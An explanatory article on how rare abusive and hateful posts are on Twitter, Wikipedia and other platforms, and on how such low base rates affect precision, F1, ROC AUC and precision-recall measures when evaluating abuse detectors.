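# Base rates and class imbalance in the evaluation of abuse detection

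## How rare is abusive content online?

Abuse detection is the automatic search for posts, comments and messages that attack, threaten or insult people. Social media companies use detectors to remove such material or queue it for human moderators, and researchers use them to count abuse in collections too large for anyone to read. A detector is usually a text classifier, a program that learns from human-labelled examples how to score new posts. It flags posts that score above a chosen threshold. To evaluate a detector, researchers run it on a test set of posts that people have already labelled and compare its flags with the labels.

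The make-up of the test set matters because abuse is rare. On Twitter (now X), where researchers have measured it best, hateful posts make up well under 1% of posts in most languages, while the usual test set is between 10% and 50% abuse. Statisticians call it class imbalance when one kind of item is much rarer than the other. A detector's result on a test set that is one-third abusive may not hold in a stream where one post in 300 is abusive, so it helps to know how rare abuse is in a given stream.

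### What counts as abuse

"Abusive" is a broad term that covers hateful posts, insults and personal attacks, and its definition varies between datasets. "Hateful" is narrower and concerns groups. In *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024), three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. A tweet is hateful if it promotes violence against people, or attacks, abuses or threatens them, because of a characteristic such as race or gender (one of the paper's examples is "Venezuelans are useless"). It is offensive if its language is objectionable but not hateful, which includes insults, threats and swearing that don't target a group ("Stop spewing rubbish, fool"). All other tweets are neutral.

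Studies also differ in which groups they count as targets of hate speech. The HateDay annotators included political camps, so they labelled "Greens are vermin" as hateful. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026), a follow-up on the same day of Twitter traffic, applied Twitter's Hateful Conduct policy of the time, which protected groups defined by race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation, but not political camps. Definitions of offensive content vary too. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024), a dataset of Nigerian tweets, limits it to personal attacks and insults, which excludes swearing at nobody in particular.

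Some researchers study abuse without considering groups. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017) examined comments on the discussion pages for English Wikipedia's articles and user profiles. About ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment contained a personal attack, and the researchers used the majority answer.

Annotators struggle to tell categories of abusive content apart. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) gave crowdworkers written definitions of offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive and cyberbullying content and had them label 300 tweets. The team then sent the 88 tweets that looked inappropriate to between ten and twenty annotators each, who disagreed about the label for most of them. So the team dropped cyberbullying, which by definition involves repetition that a single tweet cannot show,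 and merged offensive, abusive and aggressive into one label, "abusive". That label is broad because the definition of abusive language given to annotators included profanity that merely shows intense emotion, so a tweet could qualify without attacking anyone.

### Base rates, samples and error counts

The base rate of abuse, also called its prevalence, is the share of items in a population that are abusive. The population might be every tweet from one day or every comment on one website. Nobody can label a whole platform, so researchers estimate the base rate from a random sample, in which every item had the same chance of selection.

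A random sample yields very few abusive posts for the labelling effort, so most researchers build an enriched sample, which is collected to contain a larger share of abuse than the population does. Wulczyn and colleagues collected both kinds of sample. In their random sample of 37,611 Wikipedia comments, 0.9% were personal attacks. They also took 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, choosing the five comments around each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. The pooled rate of 11.7% depends on the relative sizes of the two samples and is not the rate of attacks in any real population.

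The same team's detector offers a convenient example of the standard measures of performance. Scaled to 100,000 Wikipedia comments, of which 900 are attacks, its results at the team's chosen threshold come out roughly as follows:

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 567 | 333 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 333 | 98,767 | 99,100 |
| Total | 900 | 99,100 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive, here 567 of 900, or 63%. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of abusive posts that the detector flags, which is again 567 of 900. The two are equal because Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold at which the number of wrong flags equals the number of missed attacks. At most thresholds they differ, sometimes widely.

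The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the detector wrongly flags, here 333 of 99,100, or 0.34%. It is easy to confuse with precision, which also depends on the number of wrong flags but is calculated over the much smaller number of comments flagged. The same 333 mistakes make up more than a third of the flagged comments.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. In the table, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.63. A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 would have an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two would be 0.5.

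### Measured base rates

The Wikipedia figure of 0.9% refers to a population of 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015. Each item counted is the text that one edit added to a discussion page, usually a whole comment and occasionally a change to an old one. The team's detector flagged 0.8% of all 2.2 million comments from 2015, with a rate of 3.1% for anonymous users and 0.5% for registered users.

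Founta and colleagues put the share of abusive tweets on Twitter between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the label. They collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream, a 1% feed of all traffic, between 30 March and 9 April 2017, and kept only original English tweets. The abusive and hateful classes together made up about 4% of the randomly drawn tweets labelled for the study. This is slightly above their range, but it combines two labels, one of them the broad merged class, and the team had already removed spam and tweets with very little text.

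Tonneau and colleagues found far less in Nigeria. They collected 2.2 billion tweets posted between March 2007 and July 2023 by 2.8 million accounts with a Nigerian profile location, and labelled a random 30,000. Of these, 0.16% (about 48) were hateful and 1.6% were offensive. They report that earlier estimates for large platforms range from 0.003% to 0.7%, with about 0.5% for Twitter in the United States.

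HateDay has a broader scope but covers a much shorter period. It draws on a nearly complete record of 24 hours on Twitter from 21 September 2022, about 375 million tweets. Tonneau and colleagues excluded retweets and randomly sampled 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English dominates on Twitter. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The share was lowest in Kenya (0.2%) and Nigeria (0.3%), compared with 0.5% in the United States, 1.0% in German-language tweets and 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were more common than hateful ones in every sample, 2.5 times as common in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese.

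The 2026 follow-up is the largest of these efforts. For each of the eight languages, Tonneau and colleagues labelled 30,000 random tweets from the same day. They found that an average of 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's policy, ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. Explicitly violent hate, such as calls for extermination, made up 0.025%. The 0.29% average gives each language equal weight. Weighting by tweet volume lowers it to 0.23%, because English has the most tweets of the eight and one of the lower rates of hate. Across the eight languages, this amounts to about 225,000 hateful original tweets in one day.

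### Why the figures differ

HateDay and its follow-up describe the same day on the same platform, so the gap between them cannot be due to a difference in time or platform. The table compares their results.

| Tweets from 21 September 2022 | HateDay, political targets included | 2026 follow-up, Twitter's policy |
|---|---|---|
| German | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| English | 0.4% | 0.19% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 0.12% |
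| India | 1.7% | 0.56% |
| United States | 0.5% | 0.17% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 0.17% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 0.20% |

Removing hate against political groups explains most of the German drop. These groups were the target of as much as 66% of the hate in HateDay's German sample, and removing that much from 1.0% leaves about 0.34%. In Kenya the change of definition made no visible difference. The Indian drop is harder to explain. Religious hate, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% of the Indian total in HateDay, or about 0.7% of all Indian tweets. Twitter's policy still protects religion, so the stricter count should have been at least 0.7%, but it was 0.56%. One possible reason is that in the follow-up, the first author reviewed every tweet that even one annotator had marked as hateful and corrected labels where necessary. Both 0.2% and 0.7% are defensible figures for hate on Twitter that day, depending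 mostly on how hate is defined.

The base rate also depends on which comments are counted. Wulczyn and colleagues started with 95 million comments and removed about a third of them, which were bot messages and Wikipedia's administrative boilerplate. If those contained no attacks, the base rate for all 95 million would be 0.6%, not 0.9%. A detector run on the unfiltered feed would face the lower rate. Researchers studying Twitter make similar cuts when they drop retweets, spam or tweets that contain only a link.

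Moderators may also remove abuse before researchers collect the data. Attacks on Wikipedia usually disappear from the pages quickly, so the team rebuilt every comment from the pages' edit history. A few attacks are missing even there, because administrators can delete an edit from the public record. In HateDay, posts were collected about ten minutes after they appeared. To check whether Twitter had already removed abuse by then, Tonneau and colleagues searched the whole day's posts for nine phrases that openly call for killing a protected group. They found 90 matches, of which five were genuine calls for violence, all still online when collected.

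Collecting the same day's tweets five months later, in February 2023, would have lowered the measured base rate on Twitter only from 0.29% to roughly 0.28%. By then 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, only about 2.6 percentage points more than the share of harmless tweets. This makes it less worrying that the Nigerian figure comes from old timelines, which lack tweets that had disappeared before collection. The two Nigerian measurements under protected-group definitions agree closely, at 0.16% over sixteen years and 0.17% on one day.

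The prevalence of hate differs between platforms, though the evidence outside Twitter and Wikipedia is thinner. Tonneau and colleagues note that hate is much more common on Gab, a social network with hardly any moderation. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) reports 3.7 million hate speech messages among 110 million on Parler, a network popular with the American right. That is about 3.4%, more than ten times the Twitter average of 0.29%. But the count relied on a list of hateful terms, which can match harmless messages and miss hate that uses none of the listed words. In the Twitter search above, 85 of the 90 matches were false alarms, even though its phrases left little room for doubt. The true share on Parler could therefore be well above or below 3.4%.

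Toxic content seems rarer on Bluesky and TikTok. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) applies the Detoxify classifier to posts in seven languages. In each language, only a small fraction of posts reached worrying scores. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) examines comments under videos that TikTok showed to test accounts, some set up as adults and some as minors. For both groups, 95% of the toxicity scores were below 0.3, while the usual threshold for calling a comment toxic is between 0.5 and 0.7. Fewer than 5% of the comments would therefore count as toxic, but this is only an upper limit on the base rate. Both studies use machine scores for toxicity, a broader category than hate, and these scores cannot replace human labels on a random sample.

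### Share of posts and share of views

All the Twitter and Wikipedia figures above count each post once, however many people saw it. A platform, or a regulator concerned with harm, may care more about the share of all views that went to abusive posts. Suppose 1,000 posts get 10,000 views and three of the posts are hateful. The share of posts is 0.3%. If the three get ten views between them, the share of views is 0.1%, but if one of them spreads and they get 200, it is 2%. Platforms usually publish prevalence per view, so their figures are not comparable with those from a random sample of posts.

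Outside researchers rarely have view counts, so Tonneau and colleagues used the likes, replies, retweets and quotes a tweet had received after ten minutes as a stand-in. Of the 706 hateful tweets in their random samples, 66.9% had received none. The top 11% accounted for 80% of all engagement with hate, and the top 1% for about half, although that last figure rests on only about seven tweets. This suggests that most hateful tweets reach very few people and a small share get most of the views. Hate's share of views is not necessarily lower than its share of posts, because harmless tweets often go unnoticed too. The comparison depends on whether views are more unevenly spread among hateful tweets or harmless ones.

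The team also estimated how often a typical user sees hateful tweets. At a base rate of 0.29%, someone who reads 200 tweets a day in chronological order sees 0.59 hateful tweets a day, or roughly one every two days. The figure is a little over one a day for a person who reads only French, and about one every five days for a reader of Portuguese. A feed that ranks tweets by expected engagement probably shows more hateful tweets, since other researchers have found that such ranking amplifies divisive material.

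In a survey UNESCO published in 2023, about two-thirds of internet users said they often come across hate speech online. Tonneau and colleagues contrast this with the low base rates they measured, and suggest recommendation algorithms as a possible cause of the gap. Algorithms may well contribute, but part of the explanation is that a rate of three in a thousand is enough for several encounters a week. Respondents may also have been thinking of offensive posts, which are several times more common than hateful ones.

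### Tweets sent to footballers

A detector seldom covers a whole platform evenly. It may cover one forum, one language or the replies to one person, and the base rate that matters is the one in that stream. *Tracking abuse on Twitter against football players* (Vidgen, Chung and colleagues, 2022) measured such a stream for Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, collected tweets that tagged or directly replied to any of 618 players at clubs in the Premier League, England's top men's division. From 13 August 2021 to 24 January 2022, they collected 2.3 million English tweets with text.

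Their broad definition of abuse covered any tweet that threatens, insults, derogates, dehumanises, mocks or belittles a player, but not criticism of his play, however harsh. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 2,976 tweets and judged 103 of them (3.5%) abusive and 57% positive. The team then trained a classifier, which flagged 59,871 of the full 2.3 million tweets, or 2.6%. That is slightly below the plausible range for the true rate implied by the sample, about 2.9% to 4.2%, so chance does not easily explain the gap. The classifier probably missed more abuse than it wrongly flagged, which is a reason to prefer human labels on a random sample when estimating a base rate.

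The rate of abuse in the stream varied with events. The classifier counted about 360 abusive tweets on an average day. On 7 November 2021, after Harry Maguire, then captain of Manchester United, tweeted about his team's performance, it counted 2,903. These made up 10.6% of that day's tweets to players, four times the rate for the whole period. A detector tuned on an ordinary week would have faced a very different class balance that day.

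Abuse was just as uneven across players. Twelve of the 618 received half of it, about 15 abusive tweets a day each, while almost a third received none during the five months. Only 7% received at least one abusive tweet every day. Vidgen and colleagues did not investigate who saw each tweet or how often, so these figures again count posts rather than views. But tweets that tag a player can reach him directly, so the abusive share of his own mentions may reflect his experience better than any platform-wide figure.

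The two readers found six attacks on a player's identity, such as his race, religion or sexuality, in their sample, or 0.2%, and the classifier found the same share in the full set. The researchers had expected more after the racist abuse of England players that followed the European Championship final in July 2021. They suggest that such attacks cluster after particular matches and around non-white players, so a sample spread over all players and five months dilutes them. Six tweets are too few for a firm estimate, but 0.2% is about what the 2026 follow-up found for hate in English tweets generally. On that evidence, roughly one in thirty tweets would be a target for a detector of insults to footballers, compared with about one in five hundred for a detector of identity-based abuse in the same tweets.

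## What does rarity do to precision, recall and F1?

The two detectors for tweets sent to footballers, one for any insult and the other only for identity-based abuse, could catch the same share of their targets and wrongly flag the same share of non-target tweets. The identity-abuse detector's flags would still be wrong far more often, because there are many more non-target tweets for every tweet it is meant to catch.

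### The precision formula

Write p for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. (F on its own never means the F1 score.) A stream of 100,000 posts contains 100,000·p abusive posts, and the detector flags a share R of them. It also contains 100,000·(1 − p) harmless posts, and the detector wrongly flags a share F of those. Dividing the flagged abusive posts by all flagged posts gives precision, and the 100,000 cancels:

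precision = R·p / (R·p + F·(1 − p))

Precision depends on the base rate, but recall and the false positive rate do not, because recall is calculated only from abusive posts and the false positive rate only from harmless ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 Wikipedia comments, the detector flagged 567 of 900 attacks and wrongly flagged 333 of 99,100 harmless comments. If we add another 99,100 harmless comments of the same kinds, the same detector will wrongly flag about 333 of those too. Recall is still 567 of 900 and the false positive rate is still 0.34%, but precision drops from 63% to 46% (567 of 1,233).

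The condition "of the same kinds" matters because if the new comments were harder to tell from attacks than the old ones, the detector would flag more of them and F would rise. Such differences in difficulty are the main reason error rates differ between a random sample and an enriched one.

The formula is easier to do in one's head with odds, meaning the number of abusive posts per harmless one:

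odds that a flagged post is abusive = (R / F) × odds that any post is abusive

For the Wikipedia detector, R / F is 0.63 / 0.0034, or about 185. At a base rate of 0.9%, a flag raises the odds that a comment is an attack from about 1:110 to 185:110, for a precision of 63%. When abuse is rare, halving the base rate very nearly halves the odds after a flag. Precision falls to 50% at a base rate of about 0.54%, and below that most of this detector's flags are wrong.

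F1 depends on the base rate too, because precision is half of it. In the same symbols,

F1 = 2·R·p / (R·p + F·(1 − p) + p)

In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) sorted 22 measures by whether they change with the base rate. All 22 are calculated from the same four counts of right and wrong decisions. They computed each measure at base rates of 10% and 1%, holding the detector's error rates constant. Eleven stayed the same, including recall, the false positive rate and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless items left unflagged). The other eleven changed, including accuracy, precision and F1.

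### One detector at several base rates

Wulczyn and colleagues trained their models on a combined sample of random comments and comments by blocked users. The models worked from short runs of words or characters, and the better ones learned to predict what fraction of the annotators had seen an attack. Each comment got a score between 0 and 1. The team chose a threshold using only the random comments, because they wanted to count attacks across the whole of Wikipedia. They chose 0.425, which they called the equal-error threshold because wrong flags and missed attacks balance there.

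The table applies the formula to the error rates from that threshold at four base rates. The 16.9% base rate is the rate of attacks in the blocked users' comments. The two lowest are rates of hate that Tonneau and colleagues measured on Twitter, one an average across eight languages and the other for Nigeria. Counts are per 100,000 posts, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Base rate | Abusive posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | F1 |
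|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.9% | 10,650 | 280 | 97% | 0.77 |
| 0.9% | 570 | 340 | 63% | 0.63 |
| 0.29% | 180 | 340 | 35% | 0.45 |
| 0.16% | 100 | 340 | 23% | 0.34 |

Recall is 63% and the false positive rate is 0.34% in every row. The number of wrong flags barely changes, because almost every post is harmless whether the base rate is 0.9% or 0.16%. The number of correct flags falls with the base rate, so a larger share of all flags are wrong.

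Only the 0.9% row is a measurement. The others assume that the detector would make mistakes at the same rates on different material, which is surely not quite true. Harmless comments that blocked users wrote around the time of the block are probably angrier than the average Wikipedia comment, and the Nigerian material consists of tweets. So 97% and 23% show the effect of rarity alone, and a real test on either stream would also reflect other differences.

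Wrong flags and missed attacks also stop balancing when the base rate changes. At a base rate of 16.9%, the detector would flag 10.9% of comments, about a third too few. At 0.16%, it would flag 0.44%, nearly three times the true share. Reporting the flagged share of a collection as its rate of abuse can therefore underestimate abuse if the collection has more of it than the data used to set the threshold, or overestimate it if the collection has less.

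Wulczyn and colleagues knew of the risk and compared machine counts with human labels for subgroups, such as registered and anonymous users. The two agreed reasonably well, but the test was weak. With constant error rates, a group in which 0.5% of comments are attacks should have 0.65% flagged, and a group with 3.1% should have 2.3% flagged. Their random test sample of about 7,500 comments contained only some 70 attacks, too few to detect discrepancies of that size.

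They did correct one of their results for precision. Of the comments flagged as attacks in 2015, 11.3% were followed by a warning or a block within seven days. Because 63% of flagged comments are attacks, they divided by 0.63 and concluded that moderators had acted on 17.9% of real attacks. This assumes that no wrongly flagged comment led to a sanction. At a precision of 23%, the same correction would multiply the raw figure by more than four, and a small error in the precision estimate would change the result substantially.

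At a base rate of 50%, the Wikipedia detector's F1 would be 0.77, the same as at 16.9%. Precision is already close to 1 at 16.9%, and with a recall of 0.63, F1 cannot rise above 2R / (1 + R), which is 0.77. A researcher who tried this detector on several test sets containing between 17% and 50% abuse would see nearly identical scores and might conclude that class balance hardly matters. Below 1%, however, F1 depends heavily on the base rate and eventually falls almost in proportion to it.

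The base rate can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. The worked example in Baygin and colleagues is a detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1. Its precision falls from 0.889 at a base rate of 50% to 0.008 at 0.1%. Compare it with the Wikipedia detector, which misses more but raises far fewer false alarms:

| Base rate | F1, recall 0.8 and false positive rate 0.1 | F1, recall 0.63 and false positive rate 0.0034 |
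|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.63 |

The two detectors have equal F1 at a base rate of about 26%, which is inside the 10% to 50% range of the usual test sets. The looser detector would score higher on a benchmark that is one-third abusive, but it would be close to useless in a real stream at the same threshold. Raising its threshold might make it useful, but a single F1 from a balanced test set doesn't show whether it would.

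### Scores that need no skill

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless detector would get. The average base rate in HateDay is 0.7%, under a broader definition of hate than the one behind the 0.29% above. At that rate, a detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.3%, because it is right about every harmless post. The Wikipedia detector also has an accuracy of 99.3% in its own stream, where flagging nothing would get 99.1%. It correctly flags several hundred comments per 100,000, yet its accuracy is only about a quarter of a percentage point higher than if it flagged nothing, which is why few researchers rely on accuracy for this task.

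A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). This is 0.014 when 0.7% of posts are abusive and 0.67 on a balanced test set. Flagging posts at random does worse, because precision stays at p and recall drops. An F1 of 0.70 on a balanced set is therefore barely better than flagging everything, while an F1 of 0.30 in a stream with 0.7% abuse is far better.

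The baseline for average precision also depends on the base rate, p. To calculate average precision, the test posts are sorted from the highest score to the lowest. The precision at each abusive post is the share of abusive posts in the list down to and including that post, and average precision is the mean of these values. If five posts come out in the order abusive, harmless, abusive, harmless, harmless, the precision is 1 at the first abusive post and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. In a random ranking of a long list, the share of abusive posts is about p at any depth, so the average precision is about p.

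| Strategy and measure | Base rate 0.7% | Base rate 11.7% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing: accuracy | 99.3% | 88.3% | 50% |
| Flag nothing: macro-F1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Flag everything: F1 | 0.014 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Rank at random: average precision | 0.007 | 0.117 | 0.50 |

The middle column uses the class mix of Wulczyn and colleagues' pooled dataset. The macro-F1 row needs explanation because a detector that does nothing scores 0.50, which looks respectable.

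### Averaging over classes

The F1 scores so far have been for the abusive class. The harmless class also has an F1, calculated by treating "harmless" as the thing to detect, and a dataset with several labels has one F1 per label. Researchers often publish a single average of these, commonly calculated in one of three ways. Macro-F1 is the plain mean of the class scores, while weighted F1 weights each score by the size of its class. Micro-F1 adds up the correct labels, false positives and misses over all classes and computes one F1 from the totals.

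At a base rate of 0.7%, a detector that flags nothing has an F1 of 0 for abuse and 0.996 for harmless posts, so its macro-F1 is 0.498. When abuse is rare, the F1 for harmless posts is almost always close to 1, so macro-F1 in a two-class task is roughly (1 + F1 for abuse) / 2. The Wikipedia detector's F1 of 0.63 for abuse gives a macro-F1 of about 0.81. Conversely, a macro-F1 of 0.70 on a realistic sample means an F1 of about 0.40 for abuse. This approximation fails on a balanced test set, where the F1 for harmless posts can be well below 1.

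Micro-F1 is worse, because it equals accuracy when each post has exactly one label. Every wrong label then counts as one false positive for the label given and one miss for the correct label. An invented example has 10,000 tweets, of which 70 are hateful, 430 offensive and 9,500 neutral. The detector labels them as follows.

| True label | Labelled hateful | Labelled offensive | Labelled neutral | F1 for the class |
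|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful (70) | 14 | 40 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Offensive (430) | 10 | 300 | 120 | 0.69 |
| Neutral (9,500) | 20 | 100 | 9,380 | 0.99 |

This detector finds one in five hateful tweets, and about two-thirds of the tweets it labels hateful are not. Its micro-F1 and weighted F1 are both 0.969, while its macro-F1 is 0.64. If it labeled the 44 tweets it now calls hateful as neutral instead, it would lose 14 correct answers and gain 20, and its micro-F1 would rise to 0.970. Tuning on micro-F1 would therefore give a team a small incentive to stop detecting hate speech. Macro-F1 would at least move in the right direction, falling to 0.56.

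Even macro-F1 averages three very different F1 scores, and the hateful class, which the detector was built to find, contributes only 0.08 of the 0.64. Any results table should give the F1 for each class, preferably with its precision and recall.

### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Precision, recall and F1 describe a detector at one threshold. To compare detectors across all thresholds, researchers use one of two curves. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it, ROC AUC, is the probability that the detector scores a random abusive post above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and average precision is the usual estimate of the area under it.

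The ROC curve uses only R and F, so it does not change with the base rate, while the precision-recall curve does. Researchers have argued for about twenty years over which property is better for rare classes.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) make the best-known case for precision-recall curves in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positive items with either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. At one point on its ROC curve, one classifier had a recall of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.16. With equal classes, that meant 500 correct flags and 160 wrong ones, a precision of about 75%. With ten times as many negatives, there were 1,600 wrong flags and precision fell to about 25%, although the ROC curve was identical.

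They also compared two classifiers that both had a ROC AUC of 0.8. One ranked more of its positives at the very top, where a person with limited time would look, but its area was clearly larger only under the precision-recall curve.

Their evidence from real data comes from tools that search a genome for microRNA genes, which are short and very rare. In a test set from a worm, 111 of 13,555 candidates were real, or 0.8%, close to the rate of attacks on Wikipedia. RNAmicro had the best ROC AUC, 0.886, ahead of MiRFinder with 0.772. But MiRFinder had the larger area under the precision-recall curve, 0.106 against 0.054. RNAmicro's ROC AUC makes it look like a good tool, while its precision-recall area suggests that nearly all the candidates it puts forward will be false.

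Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, replied that Saito and Rehmsmeier had mistaken a difference between the ROC and precision-recall curves for a defect in the ROC curve. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 items, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive. Each classifier's ROC AUC and the ranking of the classifiers stayed constant across the three mixes, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. They argue that the ROC curve is missing nothing, because anyone can compute precision from R, F and the base rate.

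Precision depends on the base rate, which weakens one of Saito and Rehmsmeier's claims. Their 2015 paper recommends the precision-recall plot as an accurate prediction of future performance, but that holds only if the test set has the same base rate as the stream where the detector will run. Saito and Rehmsmeier do say that test data should ideally match the population, but abuse detection datasets typically don't. A precision-recall curve from a test set with 30% abuse greatly overstates the precision to expect at 0.3%, even though such curves have a reputation for being safe under imbalance.

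The effect is also hard to undo afterwards. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the random baseline from the area under the precision-recall curve, dividing the area by the baseline, and rescaling between the baseline and 1. None of these made scores comparable across base rates, because how much the area shrinks depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. No simple conversion can rank an average precision of 0.40 at a base rate of 5% against one of 0.15 at 0.5%, and comparing them requires the curves or the raw scores.

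But Saito and Rehmsmeier have a point about how a ROC plot looks to readers. The Wikipedia detector's threshold sits at a false positive rate of 0.0034, which is a third of a millimetre from the left edge of a plot ten centimetres wide. To keep its precision of 63% at a base rate of 0.16%, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.0006 with the same recall, and no reader could see the difference between the two points. Wulczyn and colleagues' models had ROC AUCs of around 0.96, which doesn't show that more than a third of flags would be wrong. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023) also argues that ROC AUC carries no information about precision and can produce inflated results.

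The Matthews coefficient, the replacement proposed in that title, also depends on the base rate. It is the correlation between true and predicted labels, and it uses all four counts, including the harmless posts correctly left alone. For the Wikipedia detector it would be 0.75 at a base rate of 16.9%, 0.63 at 0.9% and 0.38 at 0.16%. F1 at the same base rates would be 0.77, 0.63 and 0.34, so for a rare class there is little reason to prefer one over the other.

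#### When the harmless posts change

ROC AUC stays constant as abuse becomes rarer only if the kinds of post stay the same. Richardson and colleagues showed this on a real task, predicting which parts of an antibody bind to their target. When they added negatives at random, ROC AUC did not change. When they added only copies of the lowest-scoring negative, the easiest in the data, ROC AUC rose but the area under the precision-recall curve did not change. They consider the rise legitimate because the problem is easier.

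Platforms carry many posts that are easy to distinguish from abuse, such as weather reports and birthday wishes. Including more of them in a test set raises ROC AUC, even though the detector is no better at telling a threat from a joke. Something like this seems to have happened in Wulczyn and colleagues' results. Their best logistic regression model had a ROC AUC of 0.962 on their development data, where about a third of the comments were random, and 0.972 on another set, where half were random. They attribute the gap to the different mix of random comments and comments from blocked users.

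A change of 0.01 is similar in size to the differences researchers report between models. In the same study, the best and worst of eight models differed by 0.02.

As a compromise for people who care mainly about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues measure the area under the ROC curve only up to a maximum false positive rate and rescale it so that random guessing still gives 0.5. They use a maximum of 0.1, which is much too generous for rare abuse. At a base rate of 0.9%, a detector that wrongly flags a tenth of harmless posts has a precision of 8% even if it catches every attack. A limit of 0.01 or 0.001 would suit these streams better, and Richardson and colleagues allow changes by a factor of ten where the application justifies them.

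#### Which mistakes should count most?

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out which mistakes each area penalises. They take the score of each abusive post in turn as a threshold. ROC AUC is one minus the average false positive rate at those thresholds. The precision-recall area is also one minus an average, but each false positive rate is first multiplied by (1 − p) and divided by the share of all posts flagged at that threshold. That division gives much more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where the detector has flagged very few posts.

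Suppose a ranking of 1,000 posts contains seven abusive ones, and a harmless post sits directly above an abusive one. Swapping the two raises ROC AUC by 1 / (7 × 993), or 0.00014, wherever the pair is in the ranking. The same swap raises average precision by 0.07 if the pair is at ranks 1 and 2, but by only 0.000004 if the pair is at ranks 500 and 501 and the abusive post is the last of the seven.

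McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between ROC AUC and the precision-recall area depends on whether false alarms among the highest scores are the mistakes that matter, not on class imbalance itself. They recommend ROC AUC for comparing models when nobody knows how the models will be used, and also when misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when a laboratory can test only a few candidate drugs.

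The fairness caveat comes from their third theorem, which applies when one group has a much lower base rate than another and the model's scores for the low-rate group are accurate probabilities. The single correction that most improves the precision-recall area will then almost certainly be within the high-rate group. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly tried small random reshuffles of the scores and kept the one that most improved either the precision-recall area or ROC AUC. Choosing by the precision-recall area made the ranking within the low-rate group worse, while choosing by ROC AUC improved the ranking in both groups.

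The bias was weaker on four real datasets. It was clearest where the groups' base rates differed most, and results were mixed where the rates were similar. Still, the simulated gap is realistic for abuse. Hateful tweets are over five times as common in French as in Portuguese, so a team that selects a multilingual detector by one pooled average precision may choose the one that works best in French. Calculating average precision separately for each language avoids this.

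Their advice to prefer ROC AUC when the use is unknown is less convincing for rare abuse. It rests on the idea that without a known use there is no reason to value correcting one ranking mistake over another. But the base rate alone rules out many uses. With seven abusive posts in 1,000, hardly anyone would set the threshold at rank 500, where at most 1.4% of flags could be right, yet ROC AUC gives a mistake there the same weight as one at rank 10. Rarity doesn't rule out every use with low precision, since a team looking for death threats might willingly read 20 posts to find one, but it makes the lower half of the ranking irrelevant to nearly everyone.

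In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, medical statisticians Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) see no grounds for calling ROC AUC misleading. In their view, it measures how well a model separates two groups and was never meant to reflect the costs of errors. They criticize the precision-recall area for bringing in those costs implicitly, because it ignores correctly cleared cases. They are more critical of F1, the only one of the 32 measures they reviewed that failed both of their tests. The tests are whether a model that gives the true probabilities gets the best expected score, and whether a measure either sticks to statistical performance or properly accounts for the costs of errors.

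They concede that correctly cleared cases may be largely irrelevant in some non-medical uses. Abuse moderation looks like one of them. A test that correctly clears a healthy patient spares them an operation, but a detector that leaves a harmless post alone changes nothing, because the post would have stayed online anyway. The harm comes from wrongly flagged posts, which take up moderators' time and restrict users' speech, and precision counts those posts directly.

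McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that recommend the precision-recall area for imbalanced data as a general rule. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare items, still calls ROC AUC potentially misleading under severe imbalance and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier. Most of the methods it compares come without a threshold, so to compute F1 it sets one from the base rate. In a set of card payments where 0.17% are fraudulent, it counts the top 0.17% of scores as fraud. This is the equal-error threshold, where precision, recall and F1 are equal. The method allows a fair comparison, but anyone running a detector on new posts would have to estimate the base rate first.

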